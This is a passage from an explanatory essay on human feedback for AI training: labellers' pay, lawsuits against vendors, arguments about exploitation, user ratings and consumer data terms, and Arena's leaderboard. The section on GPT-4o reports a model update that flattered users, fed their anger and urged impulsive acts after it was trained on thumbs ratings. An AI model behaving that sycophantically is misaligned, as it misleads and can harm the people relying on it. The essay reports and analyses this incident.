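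Far more people are also looking for this work than doing it. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, while the company says that about 30,000, fewer than one in a hundred, work in a given week. This surplus makes it easier for a platform to lower its rates. Infobae cites a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

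The pay can be good for people who get regular hours. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours at Mercor as in 40 at her school job. Mercor's $4 million a day averages about $133 for each of its 30,000 contractors, or about three hours' work at $45. Pay varies widely around this average because the contractors include both dermatologists and people who write captions.

Some of the lowest reported earnings come from labelling images. In la diaria's *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (2026), a student in Yaoundé earns less than a euro in four hours marking cars and pedestrians in pictures on Remotasks, another Scale platform. Liljas met a man in the Philippines who made about 50 US cents in an hour of similar work. Such work mostly trains self-driving cars and other image-processing systems, so these earnings don't show what labellers make from comparing responses.

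The best-known low wage, less than $2 an hour in Kenya, wasn't for comparisons either. Billy Perrigo reported it in Time in early 2023. Workers at Sama, a Kenyan contractor, read descriptions of torture, suicide and sexual abuse and labelled them for OpenAI, which wanted its models to stop producing such text. According to Tabletowo's *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI*, the workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at about half that. They classified each passage on its own rather than choosing between answers. A different group of labellers produced InstructGPT's rankings.

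## Whether the bargain with paid labellers is fair

The bargain between a vendor and a labeller covers more than the hourly rate. Vendors usually hire labellers as *independent contractors*, self-employed people who in theory run their own businesses, and much of labour law protects only employees. In California, an employer must pay employees at least the minimum wage, pay extra for overtime, allow meal and rest breaks, and reimburse work expenses. It owes contractors none of this unless their contract requires it.

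### The terms in dispute

Labellers' main complaints, apart from their status, are that platforms make them train for projects without pay, cut or cancel the fee when a task overruns, record what they do on their computers, and drop them without notice.

The vendors don't deny all of this. According to Infobae's summary of Posada's essay, Outlier's terms allow it to hold back payment during an investigation and to close an account without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks. Scale, which owns both platforms, confirms that it records screen activity on some projects. The two sides disagree mainly about how common the harsher practices are, whether they are legal, and whether workers knowingly accepted them.

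Strict time limits can affect labellers' judgments as well as their pay. Suppose a platform pays $15 an hour and allows 20 minutes to compare the two answers about the tenant's deposit. A careful labeller looks up whether landlords really must pay back double, and takes 40 minutes. If the platform pays half rate for the extra time, the labeller earns $7.50, or $11.25 an hour. If it cancels tasks that overrun, the labeller earns nothing. A labeller who guesses within the limit keeps the full rate. In the Skywork experiments, comparisons were much more useful when labellers had the means to check claims, so a strict limit can also leave the buyer with less useful data.

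### Lawsuits and complaints

The main legal disputes are better evidence of what workers allege than of what vendors did.

| Case | Begun | Main allegations | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI, San Francisco Superior Court | December 2024 | Wrong classification, unpaid wages and expenses | $12.5 million settlement, awaiting final approval |
| Cavalier v. Surge AI, San Francisco Superior Court | May 2025 | Wrong classification, unpaid training, docked pay | Allegations only |
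| White v. Mercor, federal court in Texas | May 2026 | Wrong classification of more than 30,000 people | Court order of 12 November, text not public on 16 November |
| noyb's complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries | October 2026 | Illegal monitoring | With the regulators; Scale denies the claims |

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives, including Alexandr Wang. He said Scale had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, summarises the complaint's other allegations, which were that Scale regularly took screenshots of workers' computers, docked pay when tasks ran past its time estimates, and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice.

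McKinney's lawyers relied on California's *ABC test*, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome the presumption, the company must prove all of the following:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

The complaint focused on control and the nature of the business. Monitoring and time limits suggest control, and a company that sells labelled data would struggle to claim that labelling is outside its usual business. A vendor might be able to show that a practising lawyer who labels for a few hours a week has an independent business, but that alone wouldn't be enough.

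The court never decided whether Scale had met the test, because the two sides settled with the help of a retired judge. The settlement covers people who did this work for Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and set a hearing on final approval for 30 October, but Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by 17 November.

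Up to about $4.2 million of the fund can go to the workers' lawyers, which leaves about $8.3 million before other costs. If 10,000 people shared that equally, for example, each would get at most $830. King & Siegel think the size of the payment shows how hard the ABC test is for a company like Scale to pass. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the law firm recruits clients for similar cases.

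Scale has faced other suits in California. AlgorithmWatch describes one from October 2024 over the dismissal of more than 500 workers without the required 60 days' notice, and another from January 2025 over unpaid overtime. In another case, Outlier workers said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

The case against Surge resembles McKinney's. Dominique Cavalier alleges that Surge made annotators train without pay and set near-impossible time limits that cut their earnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*. Surge didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Clarkson Law Firm represents both men and calls misclassification "a business model" in *AI Taskers and Trainers*. It wants unpaid wages, penalties, and court orders that would change how the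 companies operate.

The outcome of White v. Mercor may depend on whether a court hears the claims. The plaintiff alleges that Mercor sets the rates, controls working hours, watches screens with a program called Insightful, and deducts hours before paying. The complaint alleges that Mercor misclassified workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, as Koo (2026) reported in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker takes the place of a court, according to Morse (2026) in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. Mercor wants each worker to arbitrate alone, and few lawyers would take a case over, say, $200 of unpaid training. A class action pools thousands of such claims. On 12 November, the court issued an order on Mercor's requests for arbitration and dismissal,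 but its text was not public four days later, so it is too early to say which side it favours.

At least seven other class actions against Mercor were filed over a breach that exposed workers' biometric data and screenshots, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a machine-written summary. The breach shows that monitoring carries a risk that an hourly rate doesn't reflect, since anyone who steals the screenshots can see what the worker was doing.

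The privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to CNA, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris collective, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole working session. Noyb also objects to repeated identity checks with face video, and says that four workers who asked for copies of their data got no answer.

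DiPLab's Thomas Le Bonniec, citing interviews with workers, said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleeping, a worker would have just over seven minutes per task. That is plenty for some kinds of labelling, but for others the bonus is a strong incentive to rush.

Scale rejected the claims the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. It says it needs standard tools to prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that workers opt into the separate screen-recording tool and switch it on themselves. It also denies selling workers' data or using it to train customers' models. But a worker can willingly switch on a recorder without knowing how much it collects.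 Regulators will also have to consider whether workers consent freely if refusing means losing the project.

### What workers told interviewers

AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 in depth, all contractors for Outlier or its competitors. Nearly all helped train language models by writing prompts or judging answers. Workers in Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany said Outlier did not pay them for most training and meetings.

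One labeller, John, lived in Brighton and earned $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brings his real rate down to $11.25 an hour. Other labellers estimated that, counting unpaid time, they made about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the US, and $7 in Germany.

Several workers described losing a whole fee. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours on a document, corrected one of two errors the system had flagged, and ran out of time looking for the other. The worker in India who had been comparing pairs of answers had earned $20 to $30 when the platform suspended the account for breach of policy and paid none of it. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

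Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers for his 2026 article *You Could Be Next*, which ran in The Verge and New York Magazine. Infobae reports that almost all of them described rising demands, less time for each task and falling pay. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* reproduces a passage in which workers responded to an evening announcement of new tasks. One asked how long the work would last, and another wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, so they exchanged tips for staying awake.

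In a first-person account for Longreads (2026), Ruth Fowler says that four platforms hired her for seven projects and dismissed her from them between February and April 2026. She describes losing access to the chat channel and documents without explanation, sometimes while she was typing. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

Neither set of interviews is a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist in several countries and on several platforms, but poor evidence of how many workers they affect. Vendors could settle the question by publishing how many hours people spend on their platforms and how many of those hours the vendors pay for. Outlier's general manager says tens of thousands of people earned hundreds of millions of dollars there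 in a year, but nobody can calculate an hourly wage from that without knowing the hours worked.

AlgorithmWatch also heard from people who value the arrangement. One contractor liked deciding when, how and for how long to work. The job particularly attracts women who are single parents or care for elderly relatives, because they can fit it around their other duties. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin, says many people still struggle to combine care with platform work, even from home. One woman described the difficulties to Wallis but added that she knew she was free. Wallis calls the work "the best of bad alternatives" for some people.

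### How a deal that helps both sides can be unfair

People often call labelling exploitative. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on exploitation, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer co-wrote, starts from the idea that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. Sometimes this leaves the victim worse off, as when an employer simply withholds wages. Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996) concentrates on the harder case, in which both sides gain and both agree. Applied to labelling, the argument goes:

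1. The labeller is better off with the work than without it.
2. The labeller agrees to the terms.
3. The terms are still unfairly low.
4. A deal can wrong a person who gains from it and agrees to it.

So the vendor, or the developer behind it, may be wronging the labeller.

An English shipping case from 1903, *The Port Caledonia and the Anna*, shows why the last premise is plausible. The master of a tug offered to help a ship in danger on the terms "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, and he was surely better off paying than losing the ship. The court still set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200. The tug's master had used the danger to charge five times a reasonable price.

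A defender of the vendors can object that the tug's master may have had a duty to help, whereas Outlier has no duty to hire anyone in Manila, so offering work that people are glad to accept can't be worse than offering none. Wertheimer called this idea the *nonworseness claim*. It is harder to answer than it looks, but it would also excuse an employer who hires women and pays them less than men for the same work, as long as they would rather have the lower wage than no job. That would be wrong even though the employer may decide not to hire anybody, because choosing to deal with people can bring duties about how to treat them.

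The objection does show that a vendor that leaves in response to criticism may do more harm than one that stays and underpays. Scale closed Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. It cited security and said it had given workers three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyans never got the notice because of operational errors. Losing even poorly paid work overnight hurt people who depended on it.

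### Whether labellers gain and consent

Most people who keep labelling probably gain from it, or they would stop, but some labellers don't gain. The worker in India spent three days comparing answers, and John spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. Their complaint is simpler than exploitation in Wertheimer's sense, because they worked and got no pay.

Scale says that its workers know the rate before they accept a task, which is good evidence that they consent to the rate but weaker evidence that they consent to the other conditions. A person who sees "$15 an hour" may not know how much training comes first, how often there are no tasks, or how likely the platform is to close their account before payday. Outlier workers also sign non-disclosure agreements and mostly don't know which AI developer they are working for, so it is hard for them to compare their experiences.

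Having only bad alternatives doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly agree to it, but a surgeon who described it incorrectly can't rely on that agreement. Much of what the interviewees described is closer to being misinformed than to lacking good alternatives. The platform's right to close an account may be in the small print, but people learn what it means in practice only after they have put in the hours.

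Workers may also get used to bad terms. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that unpaid tasks are so normal that workers wouldn't call them wage theft. That could mean they accept unpaid tasks as a known risk of the job, or that they have stopped expecting anything better.

### Whether the pay is unfairly low

Suppose a labeller could otherwise earn $5 an hour, and the work is worth up to $40 an hour to the vendor. Any wage between the two leaves both better off, so anyone who calls some of those wages unfair has to explain why.

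Wertheimer's benchmark is the price in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's predicament. This explains the tug case, since several tugs competing for the job would have brought the price down. But Mercor's network has more than a hundred people for every one who works for it in a given week, so even a highly competitive market might pay labellers little more than $5. By Wertheimer's test, a low wage that results from ordinary competition among workers isn't exploitative in itself.

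The real market falls short of his ideal, though. Workers can't easily compare what platforms pay per hour, because the adverts leave out unpaid time. Some discover a project's conditions only after hours of unpaid training, and Miceli says the skills are mostly useless elsewhere. When a platform can also hold back money already earned, the worker's position is closer to that of the ship's master. Under Wertheimer's test, vendors can therefore defend low advertised rates fairly well, but hidden deductions only poorly.

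Other philosophers find the benchmark too lenient, because a competitive price can reflect an earlier injustice. Ruth Sample, for example, holds that people can exploit others by neglecting their basic needs or by profiting from an injustice done to them. Posada's interviews in Venezuela provide a test case. A computing teacher called Rogelio and his 13-year-old son began labelling images when the economic crisis and the pandemic left the family without income. The boy earned 18 cents for a few hours' work, and Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. One task brought them $20 in a day in December 2020. The task disappeared early the next year, and their earnings fell below the $5 a week that the platform Hive required for a payout.

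No labelling company caused the Venezuelan crisis. If profiting from hardship were enough to make a company exploitative, almost everyone who does business with poor countries would be exploitative, and the charge would mean much less. The charge of exploitation is more convincing against the payout rule, because it can keep money from people who have already done the work.

Nicholas Vrousalis treats exploitation as enriching oneself by dominating others. By that definition, a platform's power to close a labeller's account without a reason is central to the problem, even when the labeller is a dermatologist on $250 an hour. But that power matters little to a practising doctor, who can leave without much loss, and much more to a laid-off writer who lives on the platform's pay.

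It is also unclear who the exploiter would be. Mercor's figures suggest that vendors pay workers most of what they bill, so they could not raise wages very far on their own. AI developers have far more revenue, but they don't usually hire the workers or set the timers. Vendors are therefore to blame for the terms of the work, but they share the blame for the pay with developers.

### The defence, and the risk of higher pay

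Defenders of the vendors point out that the work is often better than the labellers' other options. A school social worker who earns as much in 20 hours at Mercor as in 40 at her school is not obviously being treated unfairly. An hourly rate that would be poor in the US may also be decent in the Philippines.

This is a good answer to the claim that the work makes people poorer, but not to the charge of unfairness, because those who make that charge already accept that workers gain. Defenders of the bargain also tend to compare the advertised rate with the alternative, when the relevant figure is what workers earn per hour, counting the time they spend waiting.

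Higher pay might also mean less work. The made-up developer hired 100 labellers at $25 each and stopped because the next one would have added slightly less than $25 in value. If a law raised the fee to $35, it would hire only 83. Together the labellers would receive $2,905 instead of $2,500, but 17 people would lose the job. With a different value curve, their total pay could fall.

Labelling is also easy to move. A Swahili project needs Swahili speakers, but they could be in Kenya instead of Tanzania, and an English project can go almost anywhere. A developer could also switch to AI feedback, which by one estimate costs about one-eleventh as much. These are real risks, but the Remotasks closures aren't evidence for them, because Scale never said wages were the reason.

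However, by the earlier rough estimate, labellers get just under three cents of each dollar that customers pay OpenAI or Anthropic, so raising their pay by a third would cost about one cent more per dollar. A developer could easily afford that. Whether it would keep buying as many judgments depends on how much the last ones it buys improve the model, which developers don't publish.

### Employee status, pay floors and bargaining

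Wertheimer separated how wrong a deal is from whether anyone should stop it. Banning an unfair deal helps the weaker side only if the stronger side would rather improve its offer than walk away, so a practical test for each remedy is which of the two the stronger side would do.

Employee status would make most unpaid training illegal in places like California, and would entitle labellers to overtime pay and reimbursement for expenses. In October 2026 a gig staffing firm settled a lawsuit by the city of San Francisco for $2.3 million and promised its Californian workers employee status, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. That case involved delivery drivers, who have to work where the deliveries are, whereas a labelling vendor facing the same demand could stop hiring in California. Employees can still have flexible hours, but an employer that must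 pay for waiting time has a reason to control when people log in, and the workers who chose the job for its freedom would lose the most.

A pay floor works only if it covers all the hours that the platform requires. A minimum of $15 for each paid hour would not have helped John, because it would not have covered his 12 hours of training. A single global minimum would drive work away from the countries where wages are lowest and the jobs matter most. Separate national minimums would protect that work but preserve most of the pay gap between countries. Extending the floor to all required hours is less likely to drive work away than raising the advertised rate, because a vendor can offset part of the cost by shortening the training.

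Collective bargaining would let workers decide which terms matter most to them. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has 800 members and has planned a code of conduct for the large platforms, according to casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP*, which notes that Kenya has no law on annotation work. Organising is hard for people who sign non-disclosure agreements and never meet, whereas even Uber drivers, Miceli points out, see one another on the street. McKinney's complaint also alleged that workers who questioned their pay on Slack, the company's messaging app, suddenly lost access to it. In the US, the federal law that protects union organising doesn't cover independent contractors, so whether it protects labellers depends on the dispute over their status. Bargaining would probably work best for scarce specialists, who need it least, because a platform with a long waiting list can replace almost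 anyone else.

### European and international rules

EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law. The directive covers paid work that a platform organises with the help of automated monitoring or decisions, whether online or in a particular place. It applies to work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. A labeller in Lisbon who works for Outlier should therefore be covered, while one in Nairobi or Manila is not.

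If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs a worker, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This is similar in spirit to the ABC test, but each country applies its own definition of employment, so labellers in Portugal and Austria could be classified differently for the same job.

Other parts of the directive protect even people who really are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. Platforms may not collect data while a person isn't working, or process data about a worker's emotional state. These rules address several of the complaints against Outlier without a court having to decide anyone's employment status. They also give platforms little reason to move work out of Europe, since explaining a suspension costs far less than raising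 everyone's pay. But the directive doesn't set a minimum rate or guarantee tasks, so it doesn't help self-employed labellers when they have no work.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has pursued global rules. In 2025 its annual conference agreed that these should take the form of a convention with an accompanying recommendation, and scheduled final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so it can't by itself require a platform to pay for a labeller's training.

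AI developers could act without waiting for legislation. They already agree on labelling instructions with their vendors, and could use the same contracts to require vendors to pay for required training and finished work, and to give reasons when they close an account. These terms would apply wherever the vendor moved the work. They would raise costs a little and would not settle what a fair wage is, but under them John would have been paid for his 12 hours and the worker in India for three days of comparisons, unless the platform could show a real breach.

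## Judgments given without pay by users and volunteers

Labour law and better contracts help only paid contributors. Far more people judge chat models without pay, either while using them or on public sites such as Arena.

Users give some judgments deliberately. The tenant can press thumbs up under the kind answer B, or choose between A and B when the app shows both. Developers can also read a signal into ordinary behaviour, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question, or closing the app and not coming back. Arena's visitors, by contrast, vote to help rank the models for everyone.

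### Which signals train models

Companies disclose more about ratings than about behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a trial that the company runs before releasing a model. A small number of users get the candidate, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. Of these, it names only thumbs ratings as a source of reward in training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) includes interaction logs in the data that Google may use to improve its services and the models behind them. The notice allows Google to train on behaviour but isn't evidence that it does.

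| Signal | What companies have disclosed | What outsiders can only suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | OpenAI built a training reward from them in 2025; Anthropic and Google may train on them | How much weight they carry in current models |
| Choice between two answers in an app | OpenAI uses it to test candidate models; Midjourney trains on users' picks | Whether OpenAI also trains on it |
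| Behaviour | OpenAI uses it in the same tests; Google may use logs to improve models | Whether any chat developer turns it into a reward |
| Votes on Arena | Arena publishes some of them and sells analysis of them | Which commercial models have learned from them |

User judgments can shape a product without being used in training. A developer that builds several candidate models and releases the one users like best is doing best-of-*n* sampling on whole models instead of answers.

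Users also make judgments in words, for example when the tenant replies that a housing adviser called the double-repayment rule nonsense. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, but does not explain how. A conversation contains one answer to each message rather than a comparison, so a developer who wanted a preference from it would have to infer one.

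### Thumbs data and the flattering GPT-4o

The best-documented case of user ratings changing a model is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

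OpenAI gave two explanations for the sycophancy of its April update to GPT‑4o. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, on 2 May, was more technical. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings, and also changed the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

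For example, suppose the main signal again scores the tenant's pair at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, while a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, because worried tenants like to hear that they will win. The reference model gives A 20% of the time, and β is 0.5.

| Share of the weight on thumbs | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Trained probability of A |
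|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 15% |

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its scores. They illustrate how the thumbs can do damage without outweighing the main signal. With a fifth of the weight, the thumbs take away 15 of the 35 percentage points that A had gained from training, although A still has the higher score.

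Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably favour answers that agree with the user, because people give them while reading. A tenant who learns two months later that no court will award double repayment is unlikely to go back and mark the answer down.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Users in the trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it because of their response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak check for sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn.

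OpenAI has not published results from removing only the thumbs reward. It changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs reward is a likely contributor but not a proven cause. In its first account, OpenAI describes training its models on thumbs ratings as routine, but in the second it presents the thumbs reward as new in this update. Both can be true if earlier models learned from thumbs ratings less directly.

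*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects reactions from the time, including one from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher. He took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before, and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky". OpenAI defends the data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is hard to deny. The two views are compatible if a developer uses the ratings to find bad answers for people to check, instead of training the model to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible.

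After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a release even when trial users were happy. It also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That corrects for hasty ratings, but a developer would probably have to infer long-term satisfaction from behaviour, and users can't see that behaviour being recorded. Daily use could also mean either that the model serves someone well or that they have come to depend on its agreement.

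### What the consumer terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people refuse to have their chats used for training. Their terms for ratings are looser.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default | Users choose at sign-up; outside reviewers class it as opt-out | On by default |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off model improvement in the privacy settings | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
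| Storage of ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years without the user's identity if training is on; 30 days if off | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours if Keep Activity is off |
| Effect of rating an answer after refusing | The whole conversation may go into training | The whole conversation may go into training; storage for up to 5 years | The last 24 hours of chats may go into training; storage for up to 3 years |
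| Private mode | No training; storage for up to 30 days | No training | No training; storage for 72 hours |

A user who has switched off training but gives an answer a thumbs down may be handing over the whole conversation for training. OpenAI states this in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic does so in *Is my data used for model training?*, adding that it separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it. Feedback to Google can also include uploaded files and material from connected apps.

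Anthropic's terms changed most. Until 2025 the company trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). It then gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow this, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Requiring a choice informs people better than a setting they may never open.

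Opting out of training mostly affects future chats. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* warns that old chats can still be used after someone opts out, and OpenAI's and Google's terms exclude only new chats. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to leave earlier chats out of future training too, though they stay in models that have already learned from them and in training runs under way. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not remove it if the company has already separated it from the user's account.

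Each company also makes exceptions to its opt-out. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, even when the user has opted out. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse. Opting out does not stop Google from turning chats into anonymous data to improve its services.

Google also has paid reviewers, some of them employed by contractors, read a sample of chats from unpaid users. The reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

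### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Chatbot Arena*. Visitors can vote for one of two unnamed models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and doesn't count later votes, because people might vote for a famous name.

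Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, scoring whole chat models instead of single answers. It reports the scores on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model that people prefer 64% of the time is therefore 100 points ahead, and one they prefer 69% of the time is 139 points ahead.

By early 2024 Arena had more than 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of the same response pairs. The experts agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time, slightly less than the 79% to 90% of the time that two experts agreed with each other. But the visitors chose to take part and wrote their own prompts, so the ranking describes their preferences on the kinds of questions they ask there.

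### How developers obtained the votes

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the site sends to that model. In its 2024 policy, Arena promised to publish about a fifth of the votes from time to time and to give developers, on request, early access to the part involving their own models. Developers can therefore learn more when their models appear on the site more often.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also found that some developers could test several unreleased versions in private and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If chance alone moved each score by about 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high.

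To test whether Arena data help in training, researchers fine-tuned a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When 70% of the mixture came from Arena, the model's win rate on a test made of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed much of this, saying that it publishes a score only for the version a developer actually releases, not the highest score from private testing, and that a developer who chooses to submit more models gains no unfair advantage. It also objected that the 112% figure came from a fixed test of 500 prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. That objection is fair, because the figure doesn't show how far a model would climb in Arena's own ranking. But the experiment is still good evidence that data from the site help a model do well on the kind of prompt its visitors write. Votes cast after a release would correct a lucky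 score over time, but the developer would already have announced it.

### What the votes are worth to Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025. According to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025), it raised $100 million the next month at a valuation of $600 million, said its work with developers included collecting preference data, and kept participation free. That September it launched a paid service that uses visitors' judgments to give developers and other companies detailed analysis of how their models perform.

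Arena's run rate grew from $30 million in January to $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting from October 2026. The $3.1 billion valuation is nearly double January's $1.7 billion and about 31 times June's run rate.

Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, and describes how Arena sells its users' combined preferences to AI developers at prices that depend on how many votes and prompts each customer uses. According to Sacra, Design Arena, a smaller site with about 5.3 million users and ten employees, also charges developers for preference data, while the people who supply it use the site for free.

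In its October announcement, Arena called itself a neutral third party that can test whether AI behaves as people expect (IT之家, *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*). Its paying customers include developers whose models it ranks. That doesn't show the rankings are biased, but it gives voters a reason to want the rules and data to stay public.

### Whether free use is the payment

The usual defence of not paying users is that the company takes nothing from them, because they get free use of an expensive chat model in return. This defence assumes that users know the company may learn from their chats and ratings, that they can refuse without losing the service, and that what they give is worth no more than what they get.

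#### Whether users know

The terms are public and mostly clear, and everyone on a personal Claude account has had to make a choice. But people don't necessarily read the terms. In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* (2026), Kantrowitz, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, admits he was surprised to learn in March 2026 that the main developers train on conversations by default. It would take a survey to find out how many users know, but if someone who covers the industry missed the setting, many other users probably did too.

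Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Kantrowitz that labels such as "Improve the model for everyone" appeal to people's sense of social good and obscure what the company is doing. Such labels make users who refuse feel that they are making the product worse. Training on chats may well improve the model, but the label leaves out what the company gains.

Users who know that a company trains on ratings may still not know what their ratings will do. People who pressed thumbs up in early 2025 could not have known that OpenAI was about to build a new reward from such data, and OpenAI admits that it did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Their ratings helped to set the behaviour of a product with 500 million weekly users.

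#### Whether they can refuse without loss

Engadget estimates that opting out takes about a minute per service and shouldn't affect everyday use. That is right for ChatGPT, since people who opt out keep their chat history, and Anthropic's terms mention no loss of features. But in Gemini, switching off Keep Activity stops new chats from being saved to the user's history and disables some connected apps. Meta AI users in the United States can't opt out except by not using it.

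If people can switch off training and still receive exactly the same free service, their data can't be the price of it, which is a problem for the defence. Users who leave training on are making a gift. That may be a good reason not to pay them, just as a free museum owes nothing to visitors who put a coin in the donation box. But a museum that took a coin from each visitor who didn't object would have trouble calling it a donation. The comparison is a little harsh, because people who share a chat still have the chat. Still, an arrangement based on gifts depends heavily on whether the givers know they are giving, and this is the weakest part of the defence.

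Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans and Claude's Pro and Max plans have the same training settings as free users, so free use can't be their compensation. By contrast, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or from developers who build on its models unless they opt in. The companies' defaults seem to depend more on what each kind of customer would tolerate than on what each one pays.

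Free users may also provide value to OpenAI by viewing adverts, which it began showing under ChatGPT's answers in the United States in 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने ChatGPT की प्राइवेसी पॉलिसी की अपडेट* (2026). A company that earns advertising revenue from free users has less reason to describe the service as payment for their data, although adverts may not cover the cost of running the model.

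#### Whether the exchange is roughly equal

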